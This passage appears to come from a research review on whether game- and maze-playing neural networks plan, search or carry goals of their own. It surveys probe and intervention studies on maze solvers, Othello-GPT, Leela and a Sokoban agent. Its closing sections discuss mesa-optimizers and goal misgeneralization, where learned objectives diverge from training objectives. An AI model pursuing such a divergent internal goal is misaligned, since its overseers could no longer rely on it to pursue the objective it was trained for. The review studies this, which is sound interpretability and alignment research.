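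The weakest part is evaluation, because the network doesn't predict the board at the end of each route and score it. Its procedure can still count as search, even if it just lets two signals spread and keeps the stronger one, because search doesn't require a separate score for every plan. Breadth-first search doesn't score plans, but it is a search because it systematically tries possible moves until they connect the start to the goal. The DRC does this too, though less reliably, because it can prefer a longer route and sometimes abandons good ones for no clear reason.

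A simpler network makes it harder to say what counts as planning. *a recurrent cnn finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes a maze network that marks dead ends as negative and carries the marks back to each junction. If every branch has failed, it fills the junction too. This resembles the DRC's backtracking, and in mazes without loops it reliably leaves only the correct path. But the maze network works by elimination and never has to choose between two routes that both work. The DRC uses its suppressing connections to make that choice.

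We can therefore reasonably say that the DRC searches for box routes, though in a limited and rather unusual way. There is much less evidence that it searches over solutions to a whole level, which would mean comparing different orders for the boxes or different assignments of boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues saw the network change which box goes to which target, but nobody has traced such a change to the weights. The suppressing connections compare directions on a single square, so comparing whole solutions would need another mechanism or many of these local choices working together.

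## Maze-solving networks: maps, paths and goals

A network that solves mazes might represent the layout of the maze, the route it is about to take, or the place it is heading for. These are hard to separate in the Sokoban network, where routes start at boxes and targets and stop at walls. Maze researchers have mostly studied them one at a time, in different networks. Evidence that a network represents one of them is weak evidence that it represents the others. For example, a network with a perfect map might still choose its moves by following the left-hand wall, and a network might reliably reach its goal without ever representing a route to it.

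### Maps

In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on mazes written as text. The text lists every pair of neighbouring squares with a passage between them, in random order, and then names the start and the target. The network then outputs the route one square at a time. It gets no picture of the maze, so it has to work out from the list how the passages fit together.

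A marker in the text announces that the route is about to begin. The researchers trained linear probes on the network's activations at this one marker, with a separate probe for each possible wall. In their best network, the probes could reconstruct almost the whole maze, and they worked best at the second layer. (Some of the probes had an easy job, because the outer walls are always there.)

However, some of the network's routes reached the target by going through walls. On 6 by 6 mazes, 99.2% of its routes reached the target, but only 84.0% avoided going through a wall. On 7 by 7 mazes, which were larger than the densely connected mazes in its training, 98.4% reached the target, but only 29.7% avoided going through a wall.

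The map became easier to decode at about the points in training when the network's performance jumped. But linear probes found no map in some other networks that solved mazes well, and Ivanitskiy and colleagues call their evidence that the map matters "suggestive but incomplete".

Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) ran the missing interventions in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*. They studied two transformers, Stan and Terry, which have about 19 million parameters each and solve 96.6% and 94.3% of mazes, respectively. The mazes are written as text with a semicolon after each passage, and attention heads in the first layer copy the passage's two squares to that semicolon. To find out how the networks store this information, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, which breaks the activations down into features much like those that Lin and colleagues used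 for chess. Terry has one feature for each passage. Stan uses two, a general one for semicolons and one for the specific passage, which may explain why earlier attempts to edit such maps with linear probes failed.

The researchers then switched on the feature for a passage that the maze did not contain, and checked whether the network chose the route that would be correct if the passage existed. They used 200 mazes for each passage. This often worked, and it worked better than switching off the feature for a real passage. In Stan, adding a passage succeeded in 35% of cases and removing one never did. The failures occurred because the test mazes had one more passage than Stan's training mazes, and Stan can't handle longer lists. However, Stan could sometimes use an extra passage if the researchers added it to the activations instead of the text.

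This is good evidence that the networks use their maps to choose a route. But the input already lists every passage, so the map mostly just reorganizes it. Any method of finding a route needs this information, so the edits don't reveal which method the network uses. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) has the same limitation. It uses probes to decode the positions of the agent and its goal from a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, as it navigates a grid.

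### Working backwards from the goal

*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) gives the most complete account of how a transformer computes a path. The task uses trees, which are like mazes without loops. Going outward from the root, each node leads to at most two others, and the goal is a chosen leaf. The network reads the connections in shuffled order, along with the goal and the root, then outputs the path from root to goal, node by node. It has six layers with one attention head each, and 1.2 million parameters. After training on 150,000 trees with 16 nodes each, it solved 99.7% of 15,000 new ones.

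Finding the way down from the root is hard because the path can fork at every node. Finding the way up from the goal is easy because every node has only one parent. The network uses this. Suppose that the connections include 1→4, 1→7, 7→2, 7→9 and 2→5, the root is 1 and the goal is 5:

1. The first layer copies the start of each connection to the position of its end. The position for 5 in "2→5" now holds both numbers. The first layer also copies the goal, 5, to the last position in the text, where the network will produce its next output.
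2. In the second layer, the attention head looks for the connection that ends in 5 and copies its start, 2, to the last position.
3. The third layer does the same for 2 and adds 7.
4. The fourth layer does the same for 7 and adds 1, which is where the path currently stands. The network therefore outputs 7, the node just below 1.

The first layer does the copying, so the remaining five can climb at most five levels. To test this account, Brinkmann and colleagues used causal scrubbing, which replaces activations with those from another input that should be equivalent if the hypothesis is right. For example, the head in the third layer should write the node two levels above the goal and nothing else that matters, so they replaced its output with the output from a different tree with the same node in that position. For paths of up to five steps, the network kept close to 100% of its performance.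 This test is stricter than ordinary patching because performance would drop if the heads also carried other information the network needed.

For longer paths, the network also climbs from several other nodes at the same time. It stores these partial paths at positions in the text that it no longer needs, then joins a partial path to the one from the goal if they overlap. A probe could read the stored partial paths with an F1 score of 92.8%. Replacing them with those from another tree had no effect up to four steps from the goal and hardly any at five, but a large effect beyond that. This would be expected if the network needs them only when it can't climb far enough from the goal.

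In its last two layers, the network also applies a rule of thumb, raising the scores of nodes just below the current one unless they are leaves. This helps it guess when it hasn't connected the path, because a leaf that isn't the goal is a dead end.

For short paths, this network clearly computes a route before taking the first step, and the route determines that step. It does not search in the sense of comparing several plans, because the way up the tree never forks. Joining partial paths is closer to search, since the network generates several pieces and uses one that fits. The Sokoban network also builds routes backwards from targets, but it has to handle walls and several possible routes to the same place. Brinkmann and colleagues mostly analysed inputs that listed the connections in one order, from the leaves up to the root, and had only preliminary evidence that the network does much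 the same with other orders.

The limit of five levels arises because the model must do all its computation in one forward pass. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) studies the same task in very shallow transformers that can write down intermediate steps. These transformers can first write the path from the goal up to the root and then reverse it, using extra steps of text in place of extra layers.

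### Larger mazes and more iterations

A recurrent network can take extra computation steps by running the same layers again. In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) trained such networks on pictures of 9 by 9 mazes, using 20 iterations per maze, and tested them on 13 by 13 mazes. The networks solved about half of the larger mazes with 20 iterations and over 70% with 25.

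Running these early networks for much longer made their answers worse. Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, called this "overthinking" and made two changes to prevent it. They fed the original maze back in at every iteration, so the network couldn't lose it. They also trained the network to improve partial solutions taken from random points in the process, which discourages it from learning behaviour that only works at a particular iteration. The resulting network learned from 9 by 9 mazes and solved mazes as large as 201 by 201.

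This looks like strong evidence that the network learned a general method. *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues, 2024) checked this by changing things other than size. It tested DT-Net, the network by Bansal and colleagues, and PI-Net, from *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation* (Anil, Pokle and colleagues, 2022). With 3,000 iterations, DT-Net solved all 100 test mazes at every size up to 99 by 99. Sizes count pixels, including walls, so a 9 by 9 maze has 25 squares to visit and a 99 by 99 maze has 2,500.

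In the training mazes, the start was always at a dead end. When Knutson and colleagues allowed the start to have several exits, DT-Net's accuracy on 9 by 9 mazes fell from 100% to 72%, and PI-Net's to 94%. The training mazes also had no loops. Adding loops made the accuracy of both networks collapse, and running DT-Net for longer did not help.

The failures on loops suggest that DT-Net learned dead-end filling, the elimination method that the Sokoban network's backtracking resembles. In a maze without loops, filling in the dead ends leaves only the route, but a square on a loop always has at least two open neighbours, so the loop never fills in. DT-Net also leaves loops in its answers. On 143,000 mazes, its output was identical to dead-end filling's 98.8% of the time, including when both were wrong. *NeuralSolver* (2024) includes pictures in which another recurrent network also seems to work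 inwards from the dead ends.

Matching wrong answers are much stronger evidence that DT-Net learned dead-end filling than matching right ones, since every correct method gives the same answer in a maze with only one route. But the comparison used mazes whose start was at a dead end. Dead-end filling also works when the start has several exits, and DT-Net often fails on those mazes. It seems to have learned a version of the algorithm that relies on the start being at a dead end, an accidental feature of its training mazes.

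When Knutson and colleagues opened each wall in the training mazes with a probability of 1%, which creates occasional loops, DT-Net became much more accurate overall. But it got worse at solving larger mazes, and the researchers could no longer identify a method that explained its mistakes. They suggest that the original failures may be a case of goal misgeneralization, in which a network learns an aim that fits its training but differs from the intended one. A simpler description is that the network learned a method that works only under the conditions it was trained in.

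They also tested the idea that these networks succeed because their internal state settles on a solution. PI-Net's state always settled, but it failed on some large mazes. DT-Net's state usually ended up alternating between two points, yet it solved them all. An internal state that never settles therefore doesn't mean that the network is still comparing options.

### Interventions on newer maze solvers

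More recently, researchers have asked similar questions about the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a recurrent transformer with 27 million parameters. It has a low-level internal state that it updates often and a high-level one that it updates less often and uses for its answer. Nothing in the training requires the high-level state to plan the route and the low-level state to fill in the details, although their names suggest this.

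Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, intervened on HRM's high-level and low-level states while it solved 30 by 30 mazes. Setting the high-level state to zero at every step lowered the share of valid paths by 32.5 percentage points, compared with 8.5 for the low-level state. The larger drop is partly unavoidable, because the model reads its answer from the high-level state. Replacing the high-level state with the corresponding state from another maze had little effect until the last step, while doing the same to the low-level state lowered the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 points from the fourth step on.

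Erasing the low-level state at a single step never lowered performance by more than 4.5 points, so wrong information does far more harm than missing information. Presumably the model can rebuild a blank state from the maze, but a state from a different maze leads it to errors. This shows that the low-level state carries maze-specific information that the model relies on. That information might be the emerging route, as Rodrigues and Kang conclude, but a state that held only the other maze's walls could do similar damage. The evidence for a route would be stronger if the model drew the other maze's route rather than an invalid one.

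Linear probes could also decode whether the path was valid and whether it connected the start to the goal, with about 90% accuracy by the last step. But removing the directions the probes used did no more harm than removing random ones, so the model may not need this information. This is a reason to be cautious about studies that rely on decoding alone, such as *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025). It reports that a model-free foraging agent's future position can be decoded above chance from its internal state up to 50 to 100 steps ahead. We would expect this if the agent had a plan, but also if it tended to keep going in the same direction.

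Much of HRM's route is present after the first round of updates. In *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning*, Miyanishi and Morimura (2026) studied how information spreads after that. They added noise to the activations for one square and measured where activations changed. When they disturbed the high-level state of a related network called TRM, 58% of the resulting change stayed within one step along the path, compared with 2.6% expected by chance. They conclude that such networks write information locally and that repeated updates combine it into a longer route. This resembles how the Sokoban network extends its routes, but the test used only 50 mazes and tracked changes in activations rather than in the chosen path.

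Not every maze solver shows a route growing in this way. In *TACIT* (2026), a transformer produces its answer over a series of time steps, and in each of the 20 mazes examined, the beginning, middle and end of the path appeared at the same step. The paper presents this as decisive evidence against step-by-step path construction, but the result only shows when the path becomes visible in the output. The transformer by Brinkmann and colleagues, for example, climbs a tree one level at a time within a single forward pass, and none of those steps would be visible in its output.

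Repeated updating does not amount to search either. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) argues that HRM has several stable states for a problem, some of them false solutions, and stays in the first one it reaches. A network that compared solutions would have some way of preferring the correct ones.

### Redirecting an agent that looks for cheese

The input specified the target for all of these networks, so their destination was largely fixed. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied an agent whose destination was less certain. The agent has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, and chooses each step from a picture of the maze. Other researchers had trained it by reinforcement learning to reach a piece of cheese, which during training was always in the 5 by 5 region at the top right of the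 maze. When the cheese is somewhere else, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner.

Mini and colleagues examined about 5,000 mazes in which the paths to the cheese and to the corner fork at some square. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A simple statistical model predicted which way it would go with 82.4% accuracy from three distances: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, the number of steps from the fork to the cheese, and the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese. The agent was more likely to go to cheese that was closer. An agent that only minimized its number of steps would ignore the straight-line distance from the fork, since it can't walk through walls. But the effect of that distance is small. Leaving it out lowers the accuracy only to 81.7%, and it had no clear effect in some similar agents.

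About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 map of the maze. The researchers looked at them and found 11 that are active where the cheese is. When they replaced the activations of these 11 channels with those from another maze, the agent's preferred move at the fork changed in 40% of cases if the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% if it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the agent mostly, but not only, through the position of the cheese.

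The best-known experiment changes a single number. The researchers set one of the layer's 32,768 activations, in one of the cheese channels, to +5.5. The agent then often ignored the real cheese and went towards the corresponding place in the maze. To measure how well this works, they took the probabilities of all $n$ moves on the direct route to the chosen square and calculated their geometric mean:

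$$P = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/n}.$$

On 13 by 13 mazes with the cheese removed, the probability of each move along the route to the chosen square averaged 0.647 when the researchers edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. If every move on a ten-step route had a probability of 0.647, the agent would follow the whole route without a detour only $0.647^{10} \approx 1.3\%$ of the time, or 2.6% of the time at 0.695, though it could still arrive after a detour. The edit worked less well the further the chosen square was from the route to the top-right corner. Placing cheese on the square worked better than any edit, so the network must also track the cheese in ways that the researchers did not find.

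They also subtracted the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this difference from the agent's activations as it moved usually made it behave as if the cheese were not there. Adding the difference instead did not make the agent more drawn to cheese. Adding a similar vector for the top-right corner made the agent more likely to go there, but subtracting it did not make the agent less likely to do so. Subtracting the cheese vector while adding the corner vector made the agent ignore the cheese and head for the corner.

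Edits this large may put the network in a state it doesn't normally enter, a problem that *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds with many common interventions. Mini and colleagues chose +5.5 because it worked well in one maze, so that experiment is open to this objection. The swaps between mazes are less open to it because they use values that the channels actually take, and they support the same conclusion.

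The experiments show that the agent represents the position of something it tends to approach, and that changing this representation changes where the agent goes. The representation is therefore a goal in a modest but useful sense. It is separate enough from the rest of the network that researchers can redirect the agent without retraining it. The agent has at least two such goals, and the layout of the maze affects which one it pursues.

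The experiments don't show that the agent searches, or even that it has a plan. The cheese channels represent where the cheese is now, not the moves the agent will make to reach it. Editing them is much like moving the cheese in the image, and an agent would respond to that whether it used search, dead-end filling or some simpler rule. The agent could also choose between the cheese and the corner without search, by following the stronger of two learned attractions at the fork. To find evidence of a plan, an experiment would have to edit any representation of a later turn on the route while leaving the cheese channels unchanged.

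## Othello networks: tracking the board compared with planning moves

Researchers have shown in great detail that a network trained on Othello moves represents the current board. Like the maps in maze solvers, this representation could exist in a network that never plans. It is easy to mistake for evidence of planning because researchers often call it a "world model".

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 by 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. The player with more discs at the end wins.

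In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of moves. It saw only 60 symbols, one for each square where a player can move, and was given no board or rules. Its 20 million training games consisted of random legal moves, and nothing in the training rewarded winning. In new games, its top choice was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. Memorised games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers removed every training game that began with one particular opening move, a quarter of the game tree.

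### Reading and editing the board

Li and colleagues first trained linear probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. These were wrong more than 20% of the time at every layer, not much better than probes on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong only 1.7% of the time at the network's best layer, so the network seemed to store the board in a form that a linear probe can't read.

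*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that Othello-GPT, which predicts moves for both players, represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move. A black disc is therefore "mine" on one move and "yours" on the next, so a linear probe for "black" fails when applied throughout the game. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were up to 99.6% accurate.

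To test whether the network uses the board state decoded by the probe, researchers added the probe's vector for the desired label to the activations at every layer. Suppose the player to move has a disc on C4, the opponent has discs on D4 and E4, and F4 is empty, which makes F4 a legal move. If an edit changes E4 to "mine", a disc on F4 no longer traps anything along that row, so a network that uses this board state should stop predicting F4 unless another line makes it legal.

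In 1,000 test positions, the researchers counted as errors any illegal moves among the network's top predictions and any legal moves missing from them, judging legality by the edited board. The network averaged 2.72 errors without the edit and 0.10 with it. Erasing a disc worked even better, with an average of 0.02 errors. Li and colleagues had used a more complicated editing method, which also worked on boards that no legal game can reach. This is strong evidence that the network works out legal moves from the represented board, because it could not have learned the legal moves for such boards from its training games.

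The result also holds under other rules. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks on pairs of games that share a board but differ in which moves are legal or what happens to trapped discs. A probe trained on one game could edit the network's representation of the other game's board nearly as well as a probe trained on that other game.

### Why naming a legal move needs no plan

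Let $V(B)$ be the set of legal moves on the current board $B$. If each training move is a random choice from this set, the best possible prediction for a move $m$ is

$$P(m \mid \text{moves so far}) = \begin{cases} 1/|V(B)| & \text{if } m \in V(B), \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

This formula does not depend on what happens after $m$, so a move that gives away a corner gets the same probability as one that wins the game. Calculating the opponent's reply would not improve the network's predictions, so training does not encourage it.

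This argument depends on how the researchers generated the games. Li and colleagues write that they sampled uniformly from the leaves of the game tree, which are its finished games. Taken literally, this would favour moves that lead to more finished games, so a network could benefit from estimating how many games follow each move. But Nanda and colleagues write that the moves themselves were chosen uniformly, and later researchers also report that the network learns to give legal moves equal probability.

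The Othello edits also concern the present, since they change a disc that is already on the board. Jenner and colleagues instead looked for a move that Leela would play only after the opponent's reply. Chawla and colleagues make the same distinction by using "world model" to mean a representation from which one can reconstruct the current state, not a transition model like the one a search program uses.

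Othello-GPT has some of the knowledge that a transition model would need, because it has to track which discs earlier moves flipped. Nanda and colleagues could decode which discs the latest move had flipped, and editing this information changed the network's predictions. But the network applies this knowledge to moves already in its input, whereas a planner would have to apply it to a move not yet made and use the resulting board to choose.

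In *How GPT learns layer by layer*, Du, Hong and colleagues (2025) studied a similar network, also trained on random games, and found features that predict which discs are "stable", meaning that nobody can flip them for the rest of the game. They suggest a link between these features and long-term planning. Stability concerns the future, but they label it with simple rules about the present board, such as counting a disc as stable if it is in a corner or on an edge next to a stable disc. They concede that the features may only reflect such edge and corner patterns, and the features varied between runs. A network could easily have these features without considering any future move.

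### A collection of local rules

It is less clear how Othello-GPT computes the board. A programmer would start from the opening position and update the board after each move, which can take 60 steps in sequence. The network has only eight layers, so it has to do much of this work in parallel.

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (LessWrong user jylin04 and colleagues, 2024) argues that OthelloGPT uses many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board. Under one rule, if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to that player. When the rule is wrong about who owns B4 or C4, the network usually still gets those squares right, but in later layers.

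Other rules turn the board into legal moves. There are 1,036 patterns of discs that make a move legal, or 15 to 18 for each square. The row from C4 to F4 in the example above is one of them. In layers 4 to 6, jylin04 and colleagues found neurons that detect 75.2% of these patterns almost perfectly. When they removed such neurons, the probability of the corresponding move usually fell, but only by 1.5% on average. They call their work an interim report and say they can't rule out a single compact algorithm alongside the rules.

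In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), Singh, Wen and colleagues tested this account more systematically. For each neuron, they trained a small decision tree, a series of up to four yes-or-no questions about the board and the latest move, to predict the neuron's activation. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of 2,048 neurons. Replacing well-explained neurons with their trees hardly affected the network's ability to predict legal moves, while deleting those neurons greatly reduced it.

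They also removed the neurons for one pattern at a time, then compared positions where that pattern made a move legal with positions where a different pattern did. Outside the central 4 by 4 squares, the move lost at least 90% of its probability in 34.4% of the first group and 7.9% of the second. This is good evidence that the neurons do what their rules describe. But in about two-thirds of the first group, the move kept more than 10% of its probability, so other parts of the network must also support it.

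Maar (2025), in *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, is more sceptical about interpretable rules in individual neurons. Maar proposed a set of rules for how the network computes which discs flip, then disproved it. Maar calls this only mild evidence against the heuristics account, because the test covered one narrow set of rules. The paper also describes attention layers that copy each disc's colour from earlier moves, a mechanism that applies across the whole board.

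A commenter on the post by jylin04 and colleagues raised the conceptual objection that an ordinary program for finding legal moves also performs a long series of local checks. If a parallel machine ran them all at once, they might look like unrelated rules, even though a short description could generate them all. This seems right for the legality checks, which repeat the same few patterns in different places, but less convincing for rules like the one for A4, which are only probably correct.

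Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the network sometimes gets all the legal moves right in an earlier layer than the one where it gets the full board right. Late in the game most empty squares are legal moves, so a simpler method that doesn't use the full board may be enough. Yet editing the network's internal representation of the board still changed its predictions in these positions, so it appears to use both the simpler method and the board.

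Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether networks trained on Othello rely on the board when they learn a new task. They repeatedly fine-tuned several kinds of network on small made-up tasks whose answers depended only on the board. The networks tended to treat different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. When the researchers fine-tuned one network to output the board itself, it often got discs wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves. This doesn't contradict the probe results, because a network can represent the board without relying on it in a new task. But it suggests that training mainly favoured whatever helps to identify legal moves.

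Whether the local rules add up to an algorithm matters little for the question of planning, since either way they compute the present position and its legal moves. They show that a network can achieve a lot with many narrow rules, and the worry in chess is that multi-move patterns may also reflect such rules rather than planning.

### Networks trained on strong moves

Looking ahead might help a network choose good moves. Li and colleagues trained a second Othello-GPT on championship games, in which experts were trying to win. Its top-ranked move was illegal 5.17% of the time, and the best probes misclassified 9.4% of board squares, compared with 1.7% for the network trained on random games.

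They also changed the represented state of one square at a time to measure how much each square affected the predicted move. In the examples from the first network, almost all of the important squares were those that made the move legal, while in the championship network many other squares mattered too. We would expect this from a network that has learned something about strategy, because the quality of a move depends on the whole board. But these squares are all part of the present position, so a network could use them to evaluate a move without calculating what comes next.

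Nanda remarks in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* that the network trained to be good at Othello seems to have a much worse world model. In the post's LessWrong comments, one reader took this as a sign that a network trained to win discards whatever it doesn't need for winning. Another doubted that this would happen, because training normally stops long before a network plays perfectly. The network Nanda describes is poor evidence for either side, because it was trained on only about 110,000 championship games instead of 20 million games, and it learned to imitate experts rather than to win.

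### What playing strength can and cannot show

Networks can also play Othello well without an external search. Liskowski, Jaśkowski and Krawiec (2017), in *Learning to Play Othello with Deep Neural Networks*, trained convolutional networks to predict expert moves from a picture of the board. They then played one of their best networks against Edax, a strong program that searches a chosen number of moves ahead. Each match had 2,000 games, and a draw counted as half a win:

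| Edax's search depth | Network's score |
|---|---|
| 1 move | 87.5% |
| 2 moves | 59.4% |
| 3 moves | 34.7% |
| 4 moves | 19.8% |
| 5 moves | 10.3% |

Linear interpolation between the second and third results suggests that the network would break even with Edax at a search depth of about 2.4 moves. This does not show that the network looks two or three moves ahead, because Edax's strength depends on how well it evaluates the positions it reaches as well as on how far it searches. A network could beat a shallow search without any look-ahead if its judgement were excellent, or lose to one despite looking five moves ahead if it judged the resulting positions badly.

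Liskowski and colleagues describe their network as using "no look ahead", meaning that no program tries out future moves for it. They didn't examine the network's internal computation, so their description doesn't establish whether the network represents future moves.

The network's weaknesses do not show whether it plans, either. The researchers let Edax, searching five moves deep, choose the moves in one quarter of the game, and the network's results improved most when Edax took over late. They suspect that pattern recognition is less useful near the end, where exact calculation matters more. But at that stage a five-move search can often reach the end of the game, so it would help a network with shallow look-ahead as well as one with none.

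A network's skill at predicting expert moves also doesn't show how it chooses them. The network matched the experts' moves 62.7% of the time. Edax, searching five moves ahead, matched only 59.7% but won nearly all of its games against the network. Experts calculate, but a network can learn to reproduce many of their moves without learning how they found them.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to test directly for look-ahead in an Othello network trained to win. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* leaves other strategic games to future work, and the detailed studies of Othello-GPT examine networks that learned to predict moves.

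Such a test could follow the chess experiments. Researchers would need positions where a strong network finds a quiet move that forces the opponent to give up a corner, and a weaker network misses it. They could then try to decode the later corner move from the strong network's activations before it plays the quiet one. If removing the corner move from those activations made the network abandon the quiet move, while similar edits to other squares did not, that would be evidence of look-ahead. The edits would have to leave the network's representation of the current discs unchanged. Otherwise, the result might only show again that the network uses the current board.

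## Whether these networks are optimizers with goals of their own

Hubinger and colleagues count a system as an optimizer only if it searches a space of options and scores them by an objective it explicitly represents. Of the networks discussed so far, the Sokoban agent comes closest to meeting these conditions, and the researchers who reverse-engineered it claim that it meets them all.

A loose reading of the definition would cover almost every network. Leela's output stage scores each legal move, but an image classifier also scores each of its labels, and Hubinger and colleagues say that image classifiers are generally not optimizers. Scoring a fixed list of outputs therefore isn't enough to make a network an optimizer. A more useful reading requires the score to depend on what an option would lead to, as in the definition of search by Taufeeque and colleagues.

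Hubinger and colleagues distinguish a system's mesa-objective, which it uses to choose what to do, from its behavioral objective, which is whatever its behaviour appears to optimize. Every system has a behavioral objective, even a bottle cap, whose objective would be to behave like a bottle cap. Watching a network play can therefore suggest an objective but can't show that the network represents one.

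On the stricter reading, the networks compare as follows:

| Network | Options | Search through them | Explicit objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela | Moves, and in some puzzles two short lines | Not shown; it represents lines but may not compare where they lead | A separate output estimates the chance of winning, but there is no evidence that it guides the choice of move |
| Sokoban agent (DRC) | Routes for each box | Yes for the route of one box; not shown for whole levels | Partly; each route has a strength, spread over many squares |
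| DT-Net, which solves pictures of mazes | Squares that might be on the path | Eliminates dead ends | No score for routes, only the two ends of the path |
| Cheese-seeking maze agent | The next step | Not shown | The position of the cheese, which researchers can edit |
| Othello-GPT | Squares for the next move | No; it checks legality with many local rules | None that concerns winning |

Othello-GPT is the clearest negative case. It does judge squares by a criterion, legality, but that criterion depends only on the present board.

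The maze solvers are harder to classify. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, by a FAR.AI researcher, calls a network much like DT-Net "technically a learned optimizer" because it can connect any two points in a maze, but considers its range of goals too narrow to help in studying more capable mesa-optimizers. The network may not qualify even in that technical sense, since it never has to rank one route above another.

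### What Leela might be optimizing

Leela's value head estimates the chance of winning. The network computes this estimate in parallel with its move probabilities, so the finished estimate can't serve as an objective that influences the move. A similar estimate could exist in the layers that both outputs share.

Jenner described one relevant test to Filan. The team set up a few puzzles in which either of two first moves starts a forced checkmate. When they interfered with one of the moves, Leela's evaluation stayed high. When they interfered with both, it fell by more than the two separate effects added together. We would expect this result if the network took the better of two lines, as a search would, but also if it had learned two winning patterns and rated a position highly when it contained at least one. The team never expanded the test into a full experiment, because it was hard to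 find many suitable puzzles automatically.

Jenner also doesn't know whether Leela starts from an attractive checkmate and works back to a move that prepares it, or goes through the currently available moves and evaluates each by its best follow-up. Only the second would clearly be a search over currently available moves.

In the online summary by Jenner and colleagues, Jenner expected any search in Leela to be specific to chess and to rely on many rules of thumb. The search might not represent the goal of winning anywhere. For example, a network could have separate learned preferences for lines that trap the king, win a piece or promote a pawn. Together these would make it play as if winning were its goal, even though no single part of the network represented winning. Jenner added that the team's results could not show whether Leela is trying to win or pursuing something else that usually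 goes along with winning.

Leela's policy network was also trained to imitate a search program rather than to win. If it turned out to optimize for winning, it would have a mesa-objective that differs from its training objective, though a fairly harmless one. Its play is an unreliable guide to that objective, because it sometimes finds a winning move but prefers a safer one. Someone who inferred Leela's goal from those positions alone might conclude that it prioritizes safety over winning.

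### The claim that the Sokoban agent is a mesa-optimizer

FAR.AI, the research organisation behind much of the Sokoban work, called the DRC a mesa-optimizer before anyone understood its mechanism. *Pacing Outside the Box* (2024) announced the replication of the agent and presented it as the clear-cut example of a mesa-optimizer that researchers had lacked. It described mesa-optimizers as networks that develop internal goals which may differ from their training objectives. This description does not mention search.

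In the comments on *Pacing Outside the Box*, one reader asked what evidence there was that the agent used its extra time to search, which Hubinger's definition of an optimizer requires. The reader suggested that the agent might instead be processing the present board more thoroughly, as a deeper network would. Another reader doubted that the agent would behave as a utility maximizer. In a reply, the team called the DRC "a really good mesa-optimizer candidate" and said it remained to be seen how good.

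The later analysis of the network's weights largely answers the question about search, at least for the route of a single box. From this, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* claims to show conclusively that agentic mesa-optimizers exist. The word "agentic" distinguishes the DRC from an earlier candidate. In 2023, Oswald and colleagues argued that transformers learn to fit a linear regression to the examples in their input, which is a kind of optimization but doesn't involve acting in an environment.

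The claim rests on two findings. The network plans, and the strengths it uses to choose between routes act as a learned value function. This function differs from the reward because it leaves out the penalty for each step. The paper calls the difference benign, but it would still be important because Hubinger and colleagues predicted learned objectives that differ from the training objective.

The slides by Taufeeque and colleagues define optimization more strictly than the 2024 post did, as an algorithm that considers many plans and picks the best by some criterion. The DRC meets this definition for box routes if "best" can mean "strongest when the routes compete". Whether it also meets Hubinger's requirement of an explicit objective is a matter of judgement. The strengths are explicit in that researchers can read them, edit them and predict the result, but there is no single score for a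 whole route.

A more serious difficulty is that nobody knows the whole criterion. Most of the reward for a level comes from the 10 points for solving it, which the agent gets only if no box blocks another. An agent that gave each box the strongest route would fall into the corridor trap every time, but the DRC avoids it when it has enough computation time. The objective, if there is one, must therefore include something that keeps the boxes out of each other's way, and the account of the weights doesn't yet explain what that is.

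### Whether the missing step penalty amounts to a different goal

The network tends to choose short routes because they usually connect first. A network that calculated the penalty for each route and chose the one with the lowest penalty would usually choose the same route.

The main evidence that the two criteria differ is the test in which the DRC chose a route of 13 squares over one of 7. The six extra pushes alone would add 0.6 in penalties. But the researchers had started the network with both routes almost complete. A breadth-first search would make the same kind of mistake if someone started it most of the way along the longer route. We would conclude that someone had interfered with the process that normally finds short routes, not that the search had a different goal.

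The penalty may even have shaped the network in a way that a count of squares misses. Whenever a box changes direction, the agent has to walk around it to push from another side, which takes at least two steps. If a route has $L$ squares and $k$ turns, its cost in penalties is therefore at least

$$0.1\,(L + 2k).$$

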